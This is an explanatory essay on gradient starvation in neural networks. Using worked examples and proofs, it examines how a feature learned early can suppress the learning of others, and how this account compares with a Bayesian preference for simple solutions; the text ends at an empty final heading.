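# Gradient starvation: how features learned early suppress others, and how this compares with a Bayesian preference for simple solutions

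## What does it mean for one feature to crowd out another?

In gradient starvation, a neural network quickly learns one useful pattern in its data, which shrinks its errors on the training examples. Because training works by correcting errors, little is then left to drive the learning of other useful patterns. Researchers have proposed this effect as one reason why networks rely so heavily on superficial cues. A rival explanation, from Bayesian statistics, does not depend on the order of learning.

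Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues (2018), in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks*, named the effect and illustrated it with photographs of cats and dogs. They used a public dataset with 12,500 pictures of each animal. They squeezed the brightness values, which normally run from 0 (black) to 255 (white), into the range 0 to 127 for cats and 128 to 255 for dogs. Every pixel in a dog picture was then lighter than every pixel in a cat picture. They trained a standard deep image classifier on these pictures, without any of the usual methods for keeping a network from fitting its training data too closely. It correctly classified all the training pictures and all the test pictures altered in the same way. On unaltered test pictures, it was right 43.2% of the time, slightly worse than a coin toss.

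Tachet des Combes and colleagues concluded that the network had not learned the animals' outlines and whiskers, which were still there in the altered pictures. But their experiment shows what the network's answers relied on, not everything it had learned. A network could contain a working detector for the shape of a cat's ears and still let brightness outweigh it in every answer, and its score on unaltered photographs might be much the same as if it had no such detector. To find out whether the detector is missing or just outweighed, someone has to examine the network's internals, or at least test it on pictures whose brightness favours neither animal.

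### The vocabulary of training

A feature is a property of the input that can help predict the label, which is the correct answer that comes with each training example. When there are two classes, the labels can be written as numbers, such as +1 for a dog and −1 for a cat. Brightness and ear shape are both features of the altered photographs.

For each picture the network computes a single number, the logit. A positive logit means "dog", a negative one "cat", and the distance from zero expresses confidence. The formula $1/(1+e^{-\text{logit}})$ converts it into a probability of "dog": a logit of 0 gives 50%, a logit of 3 about 95%. The margin is the logit multiplied by the label. A cat with a logit of −3 and a dog with a logit of +3 both have a margin of 3, which means that the network is confidently right about both, while a negative margin means a wrong answer. (Many papers also use "margin"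 for the distance between a data point and the boundary that separates the classes, which is a related but different quantity.)

Classifiers are usually trained to minimize the cross-entropy loss, which for one example with margin $m$ is $\log(1+e^{-m})$. This loss is about 3.05 at a margin of −3, 0.69 at 0 and 0.05 at 3. It keeps falling as the margin grows but never reaches zero.

Gradient descent lowers the loss by repeatedly changing the network's weights, which are its adjustable numbers. At each step it computes the gradient, which describes how the loss would change if each weight moved slightly. It then moves every weight a small step in the direction that reduces the loss. In practice people use stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates the gradient from a small random batch of examples at each step, or a variant such as Adam, which was used in the cats-and-dogs experiment.

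Under cross-entropy, the push that one example gives to one weight $w$ splits into two factors:

$$-\frac{\partial\,\text{loss}}{\partial w} \;=\; \frac{1}{1+e^{m}} \times \frac{\partial m}{\partial w}$$

The left-hand factor is the error signal, the probability that the model gives to the wrong label. It is 0.5 when the margin is zero and about 0.05 when the margin is 3. The other factor measures how much this weight could raise the margin. For a given picture, every weight in the network gets the same error signal, whether it helps detect brightness or ears. Gradient starvation depends on this shared factor.

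A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in training but fails when conditions change. The term describes what a trained network does without explaining why. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) collects many cases. One classifier recognised cows well on grass but not elsewhere. Another detected pneumonia in X-rays from familiar hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, and pneumonia is more common among patients at some hospitals than at others. The paper also includes a toy example in which a small network had to tell stars from moons. In training, the stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left of the image and the moons in the other two corners, and the network learned the positions. An ordinary test set with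 the same arrangement could not reveal this, and nothing in the training data indicated that shape was the intended feature.

A network that relies on a shortcut has not always starved another feature, since the data may have contained no better feature to learn. The feature that starves another may also keep working in new conditions, in which case it is not a shortcut.

Simplicity bias is the observed tendency of trained networks to rely on simple functions or features, whatever its cause. Researchers first used it to explain why networks with far more weights than training examples still do well on new data. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) examines its drawbacks. In its example of telling white swans from bears, colour alone gets nearly everything right except polar bears, while shape could get almost everything right but needs a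 more complicated rule. The paper counts a feature as simpler if a decision boundary needs fewer straight pieces to make the best use of it. On datasets built around this measure, networks relied only on the simplest feature and their outputs did not respond to the complex ones, even when every feature predicted the label perfectly.

### Two explanations for the same behaviour

In Bayesian reasoning, a prior is a set of probabilities for the possible explanations before some piece of evidence comes in, and a posterior is the revised set afterwards. Suppose a hallway lamp goes dark, and experience suggests a prior of 95% for a dead bulb and 5% for a broken wire. Someone fits a new bulb and the lamp stays dark. A broken wire guarantees this outcome, while a dead bulb leads to it only if the replacement is faulty too, say one time in a hundred. Multiplying each prior probability by how well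 the explanation predicts the evidence, and rescaling so that the results add up to one, gives a posterior of about 84% for the broken wire. If both explanations had predicted the evidence equally well, the odds would have stayed at 19 to 1 in favour of the dead bulb. Similarly, when several functions fit a neural network's training labels perfectly, the labels don't change the relative odds of those functions.

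On the starvation account, the network in the cats-and-dogs experiment learns brightness early because it is present in every picture and easy to detect. The margins of all the training pictures then grow and their error signals shrink. The weights that might have come to detect ears now receive only small updates, like all the others, and stay roughly where they were, so ear shape is the starved feature. In *Gradient Starvation*, Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020) borrow a thought experiment in which a network studies a chess book where a red arrow marks the best move in each position. Learning the arrows brings the loss to zero, and after that training does nothing to move the network towards learning chess, although every game in the book contains the information it would need. They see the harm in the network's failure to learn chess as well, not in its learning the arrows.

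The Bayesian account is based on the set of possible networks rather than the training history of any one of them. If we drew all the weights at random many times and kept only the draws that classified every training picture correctly, the functions that turned up most often would be those with the highest posterior probability. Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, estimated these probabilities for standard architectures on small classification tasks. They found that functions with perfect training scores can differ in probability by hundreds of orders of magnitude, with the simple ones far more probable. They also found that SGD tends to arrive at the functions with high posterior probability, with smaller differences that depend on the optimiser and its settings. For the photographs, the claim would be that vastly more settings of the weights implement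 "check the brightness" than "check the brightness and the ears", so training would end at the brightness rule whatever route it took.

The two accounts may differ, because training is not guaranteed to follow the Bayesian posterior. In *You Are What You Eat*, Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) use Bayesian theory to argue that a simple, less accurate solution can sometimes beat a complex, more accurate one when the two are compared by a quantity called free energy, but they grant that SGD does not necessarily find the most probable weights. In the small model studied in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (2023), the posterior shifted from one kind of solution to another as the amount of data grew, and at least one of those shifts never appeared in the training runs.

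The right fix depends on the cause. Suppose an engineer has the altered photographs and wants a classifier that uses ears as well as brightness. If starvation is the cause, the order of the training data ought to matter. Training first on pictures of equal brightness would let the ear detectors form while the error signals are still large, and some of that learning might survive the switch to the altered pictures. A different optimiser might also help if it speeds up learning of the slow feature relative to the fast one. If the cause is instead that the posterior favours brightness alone, neither change should do much, provided that training ends on the same data with the same objective and runs long enough for its early stages to stop affecting the result.

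Changing the data or the objective is a weaker test of which account is right. Adding a few hundred dark dogs and bright cats would bring back large error signals and also rule out the brightness-only function, so both accounts predict an improvement. A penalty on very confident logits is similarly ambiguous because it keeps error signals from vanishing and also changes which solutions have high posterior probability. These remedies may be well worth using, but experiments that vary only the order or the optimiser are better for distinguishing the two accounts.

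### The origin of the term, and a possible benefit

When Tachet des Combes and colleagues coined "gradient starvation" in 2018, they considered one feature that appears in every example of a class and another that appears in only some. They proved, under strong assumptions, that a simple network will stop training with limited confidence in the rarer feature. Pezeshki and colleagues (NeurIPS 2021) replaced frequency with a more general notion of a feature's strength and gave a formal definition of gradient starvation. Their definition concerns the state in which training settles, and *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) fairly notes that Pezeshki and colleagues do not explicitly show gradients diminishing during training.

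Later work also uses the term for related cases. *Grokking as Structural Inference* (2026) applies it to transformers, the architecture behind most language models, when one set of layers memorises the training answers before another has learned which parts of the input matter. Memorisation is not a feature in the sense used above, but it starves the other layers in the same way, by shrinking the error signal.

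Both of the original papers also describe a benefit of the effect. A network with millions of weights can overfit, meaning it learns accidents of its training set that will not recur, such as a smudge that happens to appear in three of the dog pictures. Once a strong feature has brought the loss close to zero, little error signal is left for learning the smudge either. Tachet des Combes and colleagues suggested that this might help explain why deep networks generalise as well as they do, and compared it to Occam's razor because the network converges first to the simplest explanation. Pezeshki and colleagues added that the argument depends on training and test data coming from the same source. The dominant features will then predict the label in both, and the network loses little by never learning the weaker ones.

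They offered this as a conjecture, and their own results support it only unevenly. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, ordinary test accuracy was 92.9% with a penalty they designed to relieve starvation and 92.8% without it. If starvation had been protecting those networks from overfitting, relieving it should have lowered accuracy. Average accuracy did fall, from 94.6% to 91.6%, on a task of classifying celebrities' hair colour. But hair colour was correlated with gender in that dataset, so the drop may reflect weaker reliance on a shortcut that still helped average accuracy, rather than overfitting.

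Shah and colleagues give a stronger counterexample. In one of their synthetic datasets, the simple feature allowed at most 95% accuracy and the complex features allowed 100%, but the networks still relied on the simple one. The training and test data came from the same source, so the preference for simplicity reduced accuracy in the setting where, according to the conjecture, it should be harmless.

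*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) gives better evidence that a preference for simple features can protect a network from relying on features that fail on new data, although its theory concerns how long a solution takes to describe, not starvation. The researchers trained networks to judge whether a handwritten digit was smaller or greater than 5, and added watermarks, small pixel patterns that predicted the answer very well but came in many versions that a network had to memorise. The watermarks also differed between data sources, so a rule based on them could fail on a new source. With a moderate amount of training data, the networks relied mostly on the shape of the digit, which predicts the answer in every source. With much more data, they switched to the watermarks. It is hard to say how often real tasks look like this. *Do We Always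 Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) reports that networks generalised better on tabular data, regression, shortcut learning and algorithmic tasks after a change to their activation functions (the nonlinear step inside each unit) led them to more complex solutions.

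## How does learning one feature weaken the signal for the rest?

The push that one example gives to a weight $w$ is, as before, the error signal times the effect of $w$ on the margin. The error signal appears there because the loss falls at exactly that rate as the margin grows. If $f$ is the network's logit and $y$ the label, the margin is $m = yf$, and the effect on the margin splits again:

$$-\frac{\partial\,\text{loss}}{\partial w} \;=\; \underbrace{\frac{1}{1+e^{m}}}_{\text{error signal}} \times \underbrace{y}_{\text{label}} \times \underbrace{\frac{\partial f}{\partial w}}_{\text{gradient of the logit}}$$

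The error signal depends only on the total margin, regardless of which features contribute to it. Once the network classifies a picture correctly with 99% confidence, the signal has fallen from 0.5 to 0.01, so the weights that might detect ears receive a fiftieth of the signal they received at the start.

In a deep network, the gradient of the logit also changes during training, because each layer's influence on the output depends on the other layers. The gradient of the loss with respect to a weight can therefore grow for a while even as the error signal shrinks. This doesn't happen in a linear model, $f = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, because the gradient of the logit with respect to $w_1$ is always $x_1$.

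Each example has its own error signal, and the update to a weight is the sum of the contributions from all examples. A feature therefore loses signal only on examples that the network already gets right using other features. If the network could have classified only nine tenths of the cat and dog pictures by brightness, the error signals on the remaining tenth would have stayed large, and it could have learned about ears from those pictures.

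*Gradient Starvation* illustrates this with a small experiment in which a network with 500 hidden units learned to separate two classes of points in a plane. When no straight line could separate the classes, the network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. After the researchers shifted the points slightly, so that a straight line just fit between the classes, the network used only the horizontal coordinate. This fits the starvation account, because the horizontal coordinate alone could now classify every example correctly. But a preference for straight boundaries would produce the same result.

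### A worked example

Suppose that every example, after multiplying by its label, is $x = (3, 1)$. Both features always point to the right answer, but feature 1 is three times as strong. The model is linear and its weights start at zero. It follows gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, so that training time becomes continuous. The margin is $m = 3w_1 + w_2$, and the weights grow at the rates

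$$\frac{dw_1}{dt} = \frac{3}{1+e^{m}}, \qquad \frac{dw_2}{dt} = \frac{1}{1+e^{m}}$$

Since $w_1$ always grows three times as fast as $w_2$, the margin is $9w_2 + w_2 = 10w_2$, and feature 2 supplies one tenth of it throughout training. The margin itself grows at the rate $10/(1+e^m)$. Integrating from zero gives

$$m + e^{m} - 1 = 10t$$

The model reaches 99% confidence when $e^m = 99$, at a margin of about 4.6 and a time of 10.3. Feature 2 then contributes 0.46 of that margin. On an input with only feature 2, the model would be 61% confident.

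A weak feature is slow to learn even with no competition, so that figure alone doesn't show that feature 1 interfered with learning feature 2. To test this, we can delete feature 1 and train on feature 2 for the same length of time. The equation becomes $m + e^m - 1 = t$. At time 10.3, the margin is 2.2 and the confidence is 90%.

The two runs train feature 2 for the same time and differ only in whether feature 1 is present, so suppression accounts for the gap between 61% and 90%. Even without suppression, feature 2 is learned more slowly than feature 1 because it is weaker. Trained alone until time 10.3, feature 1 would reach 98.9%, compared with 90% for feature 2.

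| Time | Error signal, both features | Confidence on feature 2 after joint training | Error signal, feature 2 trained alone | Confidence on feature 2 trained alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 50% | 0.50 | 50% |
| 1 | 0.10 | 55% | 0.39 | 61% |
| 10.3 | 0.010 | 61% | 0.10 | 90% |
| 100 | 0.0010 | 67% | 0.010 | 99% |

Feature 1 also ends up with a smaller margin than if it had trained alone. At time 10.3 its margin is 4.14 instead of 4.49, a loss of about 8%, compared with 79% for feature 2. The same reduced error signal trains both features, but feature 1 caused most of the reduction and had already gained most of its margin.

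The delay grows enormously if we require a larger contribution from the weak feature. Trained alone, feature 2 reaches 99% at time 103. With feature 1 present, feature 2 supplies only a tenth of the total margin, so the total has to reach 46 before feature 2 contributes the 4.6 needed for 99%. This takes until time $99^{10}/10$, or about $9 \times 10^{18}$, so the suppression in this model does eventually end, but only after an extremely long time.

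### When the weaker feature is rare

The original theorem is about how often a feature occurs, not how strong it is. Tachet des Combes and colleagues suppose that every example of one class contains feature 1 and only a fraction $\lambda$ also contains feature 2. Neither feature occurs in the other class, so either is enough to identify the class. Their Theorem 6.1 limits how confident the network can be about an input containing only feature 2 at the point in training when the network has become confident about all the training examples of the class.

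The network has one hidden layer. The proof follows a single hidden unit that responds only to the class in question. Let $\alpha$ be its response to feature 1, $\beta$ its response to feature 2, and $z$ the positive weight that carries its response to the output. If both features have length one, which the proof takes for granted, the logit is $z(\alpha+\beta)$ for examples with both features and $z\alpha$ for examples with feature 1 only. For feature 2 by itself, a case that never occurs in training, it is $z\beta$. Under gradient flow the two responses grow at the rates

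$$\beta' = \lambda\,\frac{z}{1+e^{z(\alpha+\beta)}}, \qquad \alpha' = \beta' + (1-\lambda)\,\frac{z}{1+e^{z\alpha}}$$

The unit learns feature 2 only from the fraction $\lambda$ of examples that contain it. Those examples contribute equally to learning feature 1, which the unit also learns from all the others. As $\alpha$ grows, it enlarges the denominator in the formula for $\beta'$, so learning feature 1 slows the learning of feature 2.

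Because $z$ stays positive, $\beta$ can only increase, and if it starts above zero it stays there. Examples with both features therefore always have a larger margin, and a smaller error signal, than examples with feature 1 only. If we replace the larger error signal in $\alpha'$ with the smaller one, the result can only go down:

$$\alpha' \;\ge\; \beta' + (1-\lambda)\,\frac{z}{1+e^{z(\alpha+\beta)}} \;=\; \beta' + \frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda}\,\beta' \;=\; \frac{\beta'}{\lambda}$$

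So $\alpha$ always grows at least $1/\lambda$ times as fast as $\beta$. If $\alpha$ also starts at least $1/\lambda$ times as large as $\beta$, then $\beta \le \lambda\alpha$ throughout training.

Training stops when the network gives every example of the class a probability of at least $1-\delta$. The examples with feature 1 only get there last, so at that moment $z\alpha = \log\frac{1-\delta}{\delta}$. The logit for feature 2 by itself is $z\beta$, which is at most $\lambda$ times this, and so

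$$P(\text{correct class} \mid \text{feature 2 only}) \;\le\; \frac{1}{1+e^{-\lambda\log\frac{1-\delta}{\delta}}}$$

which completes the proof. The bound gives these values:

| Confidence at which training stops ($1-\delta$) | $\lambda = 0.5$ | $\lambda = 0.2$ | $\lambda = 0.1$ | $\lambda = 0.01$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 91% | 71% | 61% | 51% |
| 99.99% | 99% | 86% | 72% | 52% |

The published table labels its first column $\delta$, but the values are $1-\delta$. When feature 2 appears in a tenth of the examples, the network can be at most 61% confident about it at the 99% stopping point. The worked example gave the same number because the weaker feature's logit was also a tenth of $\log 99$.

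Some of the assumptions are strong. The hidden units have to tell the two classes apart before training begins, and with $\lambda = 0.1$ the unit's response to feature 1 has to start at least ten times as large as its response to feature 2. Tachet des Combes and colleagues acknowledge that this starting point is partly unfair, and they prove a version without it. If both responses start at 0.1 and $z$ ends up equal to $\alpha$, as they assume, the 61% rises only to about 66%, so most of the effect doesn't come from the head start.

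A more serious limitation is that the theorem compares feature 2 with feature 1, whereas a test of suppression has to compare how feature 2 is learned with and without feature 1. A feature that appears in a tenth of the examples gets a tenth of the pushes even without suppression. When the theorem's equations are solved numerically for $\lambda = 0.1$, with $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $z$ all starting at 0.1, feature 1 surprisingly helps the network learn feature 2. The network is about 64% confident about feature 2 by itself when training reaches the 99% stopping point, compared with only about 52% after the same time without feature 1.

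Feature 1 initially helps feature 2 through $z$, which both features use. Feature 1 makes $z$ grow quickly, and a larger $z$ amplifies the response to feature 2 and speeds up its learning. Later in training, strong suppression outweighs this help. After about ten times as much training, feature 2 reaches 99% when trained alone but only about 70% when trained alongside feature 1. The low percentages in the table therefore mostly reflect slow learning before the 99% stopping point, at least from this starting point.

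### Is cross-entropy essential?

Both calculations used cross-entropy, but other losses also have a shared error signal that shrinks. With squared loss, $\tfrac12(f-y)^2$, that signal is the residual $1-m$. In the $(3,1)$ example, all learning stops as the margin approaches its target of 1, and feature 2 contributes only 0.1 of that margin. Trained alone, it would have contributed 1. Squared loss therefore also suppresses feature 2, and with this loss the weight on feature 2 never catches up.

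*Gradient Starvation* contrasts the coupled learning under cross-entropy with the simpler behaviour of squared loss. For a model that is linear in its weights, squared loss does split training into independent processes along perpendicular directions, but these directions are usually mixtures of features, so learning one feature can still affect another. In the example, all the learning happens along the direction $(3,1)$, which contains both features, and the perpendicular direction $(1,-3)$ never receives any gradient.

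Under squared loss, the model learns features 1 and 2 independently only if the products $x_1x_2$ sum to zero over the dataset. That can't happen when both features point to the right label in every example, because every product is then positive. Cross-entropy can couple the features even when the products sum to zero, because its error signal is a nonlinear function of the total margin and can't be split into one part per feature.

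Hinge loss, $\max(0, 1-m)$, makes the cutoff abrupt. Its error signal is 1 until the margin reaches 1, and zero from then on. In the $(3,1)$ example, feature 2 learns at the same rate with or without feature 1 until time 0.1, when the total margin reaches 1 and learning stops, with feature 2 again at 0.1. Without feature 1, it would have kept learning until time 1.

Tachet des Combes and colleagues found that hinge loss trains their network much faster than cross-entropy, since the gradient stays strong until an example reaches the margin. Hinge loss can still cause starvation, because the gradient then drops to zero, which can leave the weaker feature just as far behind as it would be under cross-entropy.

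The features share an error signal, which shrinks as their combined output nears its goal. With a loss of $-m$, which falls without limit as the margin $m$ grows, the error signal would be constant, and feature 2 would learn just as fast with a competitor as without one. With cross-entropy, the error signal keeps shrinking but never reaches zero on data like these, so the weaker feature always receives a small gradient.

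### Slow learning under the same name

Other researchers have used "gradient starvation" more loosely. Zhao and Du (2026), in *Syntax vs. Semantics*, apply it to transformers that learn surface patterns, such as punctuation in code, well before they learn which earlier definition a variable refers to. In part of their argument, they approximate the loss by a quadratic that is steep in the "syntactic" directions and shallow in the "semantic" ones. They show that the syntactic part of the gradient is then much larger than the semantic part, and call this starvation.

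In a quadratic bowl, though, gradient flow shrinks the error along each principal direction at its own rate, whatever happens in the others. Suppose the curvature is 10 in one direction and 0.1 in another. After one unit of time the error in the steep direction has practically vanished, while 90% of the error in the shallow direction remains. If we deleted the steep direction, 90% would still remain. The shallow direction is slow, but nothing is suppressing it. (Real training takes finite steps, and a steep direction limits how large they can be before training becomes unstable. That can hold back a shallow direction, but through the choice of step size instead of a shared error signal.)

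Zhao and Du also describe a mechanism that does suppress other features. A transformer's attention layers divide a fixed total of attention among the input tokens, and the gradient for a token's attention score is proportional to that token's current share. If a punctuation mark's score exceeds the relevant variable's score by 5, the variable's share is at most about 0.7%, so the gradient for its score is also small. In the formula at the start of this section, the gradient of the logit has shrunk, but the error signal may still be large.

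Their measurements fit that second mechanism better than starvation in the original sense, which occurs only when the loss on the relevant examples is already low. In a small transformer trained on synthetic code, the gradients on variable tokens stayed low while the loss was still high, and rose sharply later. Learning punctuation also seems unlikely to directly lower the error signal for variable names, because a language model has a separate error signal for each token it predicts.

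The same researchers found that the model learned the variable dependencies sooner when they blocked the gradients from syntactic tokens or removed much of the syntax from the data. These results suggest some kind of interference, since the blocking would have made no difference in a quadratic bowl with separate directions, but they don't show that the shared error signal is the cause.

### Have researchers watched the gradients fall?

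Yan, Wang and colleagues (2026) came closer to measuring this directly in *Beyond the Aggregation Dilemma*. They classified items that each have text and an image and are linked in a graph. Text was the stronger source on the Grocery dataset. With one set of input features, a text-only classifier was right 86.6% of the time, compared with 73.4% for an image-only classifier. They then trained a network with a separate encoder for each source and recorded the size of the gradients that reached each encoder.

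When the encoders shared a single loss on the combined prediction, the gradients rose at first but soon fell. When the researchers added a separate loss for each encoder's own prediction, the gradients stayed substantial. The formula predicts this, because a confident text encoder can't shrink the error signal of a loss that depends only on the image.

But gradients also fall when a network succeeds at its task. In the worked example, feature 2's error signal fell from 0.5 to 0.10 by time 10.3 even without a competitor, and to 0.010 with one. A test for suppression has to compare training with and without the competitor, and Yan and colleagues did not plot the gradients of an image encoder trained by itself. Their measurement covers one dataset and is consistent with starvation, but it doesn't show how much of the fall the text encoder caused.

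They also corrupted the stronger source at test time to see how well the network could use the weaker one. On Grocery, the F1 score (a measure of accuracy that here gives every class equal weight) fell from 81.2 to 12.4 for the network trained with the shared loss alone, and from 80.8 to 40.3 for the network trained with the separate losses. The two networks scored almost the same on intact data, so the extra training of the image encoder showed only when the stronger source was corrupted.

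An image-only classifier scored 66.6 on the same dataset with the stronger of the two sets of input features tested. Starvation doesn't necessarily explain the whole gap between 12.4 and 66.6, because the corrupted text still fed into the combined prediction and could outweigh the output of an image encoder that had learned a good deal.

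## What does the 2021 theory prove, and is it about training or its endpoint?

In the calculations so far, the amount of suppression depended on when training stopped. *Gradient Starvation* avoids this by defining starvation in terms of the state training converges to. This makes the result exact, but it also makes it harder to say that the result is about training rather than its endpoint.

### Features as directions in weight space

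The theory covers very wide networks. The wider a network is, the less each weight needs to move during training, and in the limit the logit becomes a linear function of the changes in the weights. If $\theta$ lists those changes, the margin of example $i$ is

$$m_i = y_i\,\phi(x_i)\cdot\theta$$

where $\phi(x_i)$ is the gradient of the logit for that example at the start of training. (The theory subtracts whatever the untrained network outputs.) Researchers call this the neural tangent kernel regime. The network can still draw curved boundaries, because $\phi$ depends on the input in a nonlinear way, but $\phi$ itself never changes.

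The label-signed gradients $y_i\phi(x_i)$ form the rows of a matrix, one per training example. The singular value decomposition of this matrix, $USV^T$, gives a set of perpendicular directions in weight space. In this theory, a feature is one of these directions, which is a narrower use of the word than before. Each feature has a strength $s_j$ and a pattern across the examples, given by column $j$ of $U$. The feature points to the right label in examples where its entry is positive and to the wrong label where its entry is negative.

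With two examples and two weights, suppose the rows are $(4.8, -1.2)$ and $(3.6, 1.6)$. Feature 1 is the direction of the first weight, with strength $\sqrt{4.8^2+3.6^2} = 6$ and pattern $(0.8, 0.6)$, so it helps with both examples. Feature 2 is the direction of the second weight, with strength 2 and pattern $(-0.6, 0.8)$, so it helps with the second example but hurts on the first.

The network's response to a feature, $z_j$, is the sum of the margins weighted by the feature's pattern. Here $z_1 = 0.8m_1 + 0.6m_2$. The response also equals the feature's strength times the distance the weights have moved in the feature's direction.

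The theory requires the patterns to be perpendicular, so if one feature points to the right label in every example, any other feature must point to the wrong label in at least one of them (or be absent wherever the first is present). If brightness and ear shape were both perfect predictors, they could not be two separate features in this theory. The decomposition would mix them, and the second direction would contain something like the variation in ear shape that doesn't go along with brightness.

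### From many weights to one number per example

The loss is the cross-entropy plus a ridge penalty, better known in deep learning as weight decay:

$$L(\theta) = \sum_i \log(1+e^{-m_i}) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta\|^2$$

(The letters $\lambda$ and $\alpha$ had other meanings in the 2018 theorem. Here $\lambda$ is the size of the penalty.)

Under cross-entropy, the equations for the weights are coupled and hard to solve. Pezeshki and colleagues therefore switch to a dual problem, which has one unknown per training example instead of one per weight. The technique comes from *Probabilistic Kernel Regression Models* (1999), which used dual formulations to extend standard regression models. It rests on an identity for the loss of a single example:

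$$\log(1+e^{-m}) = \max_{0<\alpha<1}\big[H(\alpha) - \alpha m\big], \qquad H(\alpha) = -\alpha\log\alpha-(1-\alpha)\log(1-\alpha)$$

The maximum occurs at $\alpha = 1/(1+e^m)$, which is the error signal. So we can give every example its own $\alpha_i$ and look for the best $\theta$ and the best $\alpha_i$ together. For any fixed choice of the $\alpha_i$, the best weights are

$$\theta = \frac{1}{\lambda}\sum_i \alpha_i\,y_i\,\phi(x_i)$$

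Each example moves the weights along its own gradient, in proportion to its error signal. Substituting this back leaves a problem in the $\alpha_i$ alone, and gradient ascent on that problem gives

$$\frac{d\alpha_i}{dt} = \eta\left(\log\frac{1-\alpha_i}{\alpha_i} - m_i(\alpha)\right), \qquad m(\alpha) = \frac{1}{\lambda}\,US^2U^T\alpha$$

where $\eta$ is a learning rate. The logarithm is the margin that would go with an error signal of $\alpha_i$, and $m_i(\alpha)$ is the margin that the current weights produce. If the weights produce more than that, $\alpha_i$ falls, and if they produce less, it rises. At the fixed point the two agree for every example. The final responses are then

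$$z^* = \frac{1}{\lambda}S^2U^T\alpha^*$$

The features interact through the matrix $US^2U^T$, because its off-diagonal entries let one example's error signal affect another example's margin.

The differential equation describes a different process from training, although both end at the same solution. It can be mistaken for a description of training because it seems to show error signals shrinking as the network learns. In real training, the error signal is $1/(1+e^{m_i})$ at every moment, whereas $\alpha_i$ in the dual equation generally equals that quantity only at the end. Pezeshki and colleagues acknowledge in their appendix that the two sets of dynamics need not match, and say that the theory builds on the solution they share. They plot both in a toy experiment, where the paths differ but the endpoints coincide.

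The definition uses only that endpoint. In *Gradient Starvation*, feature $i$ starves feature $j$ if

$$\frac{dz_j^*}{d(s_i^2)} < 0$$

where the star marks the training optimum, the point at which the gradient of the loss is zero. In words, making feature $i$ stronger lowers the final response to feature $j$. This is a graded version of deleting the competitor and training again, and it compares the endpoints of two training problems. Nothing in it refers to which feature the network learned first.

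### Theorem 2

Theorem 2 applies the definition to two examples and two features with the patterns

$$U = \begin{pmatrix}\sqrt{1-\delta^2} & -\delta\\ \delta & \sqrt{1-\delta^2}\end{pmatrix}$$

where $\delta$ is small and positive. If $\delta$ were zero, each feature would appear in only one example and the two would not interact. With $\delta > 0$, feature 1 belongs mainly to example 1 but also helps a little with example 2, from which the network learns feature 2. The theorem states that if feature 1 is the stronger, then $dz_2^*/d(s_1^2) < 0$, so it starves feature 2.

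The published proof passes through long expressions, but there is a shorter route. Let $\alpha_1, \alpha_2$ and $m_1, m_2$ be the error signals and margins at the optimum when $\delta = 0$, and let $v_i = \alpha_i(1-\alpha_i)$, which is how fast error signal $i$ falls as its margin grows. Solving the fixed-point condition to first order in $\delta$ gives

$$z_2^* \approx m_2 - \delta\,\frac{s_2^2}{\lambda+v_2s_2^2}\,\big(\alpha_1 + v_2m_1\big)$$

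Strengthening feature 1 raises $m_1$ and leaves $m_2$, $v_2$ and $s_2$ unchanged, so only the last bracket matters. The term $v_2m_1$ grows, since feature 1 now contributes more to the output on example 2 and reduces that example's error signal. The term $\alpha_1$ shrinks, which helps feature 2 because example 1 was opposing it. The bracket changes by $v_2 - v_1$ per unit of $m_1$. When feature 1 is stronger, example 1 has the smaller error signal, so $v_1 < v_2$, the bracket grows and $z_2^*$ falls.

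The sign of $\delta$ also matters. If it were negative, feature 1 would point to the wrong label on example 2, and strengthening feature 1 would raise the final response to feature 2. So coupling between features is not enough for starvation in this setting. The strong feature must also help the model correctly classify the examples from which it would otherwise learn the weak one, as brightness does in the pictures of cats and dogs.

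The theorem proves the direction of the effect, but the effect can be small. With $\lambda = 0.01$ and $s_2 = 2$, tripling the strength of feature 1, $s_1$, from 2 to 6 lowers the response to feature 2 from 4.01 to 3.90 when the coupling $\delta$ is 0.1, and from 0.90 to 0.62 when it is 0.6, as in the two-row example above. Pezeshki and colleagues used the pattern from that example in their toy experiment and also found that the response to feature 2 fell as $s_1$ went from 2 to 6.

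### How far the theorem reaches

Some of the simplifications look harmless. The proof of Theorem 2 replaces $\log(1-\alpha)$ with $-\alpha$, which is accurate when error signals are close to zero. For an uncoupled feature of strength 2 with $\lambda = 0.01$, the approximate and exact equations both give a response of 4.48. The restriction to small coupling is also less serious than it sounds, because the effect still appears at a coupling of 0.6. The theorem covers only two features and binary labels, though Pezeshki and colleagues argue that the same reasoning applies to more features and more classes.

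The assumption that $\phi$ never changes is harder to set aside. Gradient starvation is supposed to explain why a network fails to discover a feature, such as why it never builds a detector for ears. In the linearised network, any sensitivity to ears is already present in the random starting weights, and training only changes how much the network uses it. The theorem therefore shows how a strong feature reduces the use of a weak one that is already available, but not that it prevents a deep network from forming the weak one in its hidden layers. The paper's experiments are evidence that something similar happens in ordinary networks, whose internal features do change.

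Pezeshki and colleagues illustrate the theorem with the experiment described earlier, in which a small shift of the points replaced a curved boundary with a nearly straight one. The dataset is called two moons because its two classes form interlocking crescents. They also tracked the responses to two of the network's features. After the shift, one response ended higher and the other lower. The experiment is only a loose illustration of the theorem, because moving the points changes the features' patterns as well as their strengths.

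Longer training did not bring back the curved boundary, and neither did weight decay, dropout (randomly switching off units during training), batch normalisation (rescaling the signals between layers), a different architecture, a different coordinate system, or replacing gradient descent with Adam. Only the 2021 paper's own penalty on the logits produced a curved boundary. If the preference for one coordinate depended delicately on the path training took, one might expect a new optimiser to disturb it. I wouldn't put much weight on a small experiment that tried only one alternative optimiser, but the result fits a preference determined by the optimum better than one determined by the path.

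### The same optimum, read as a Bayesian estimate

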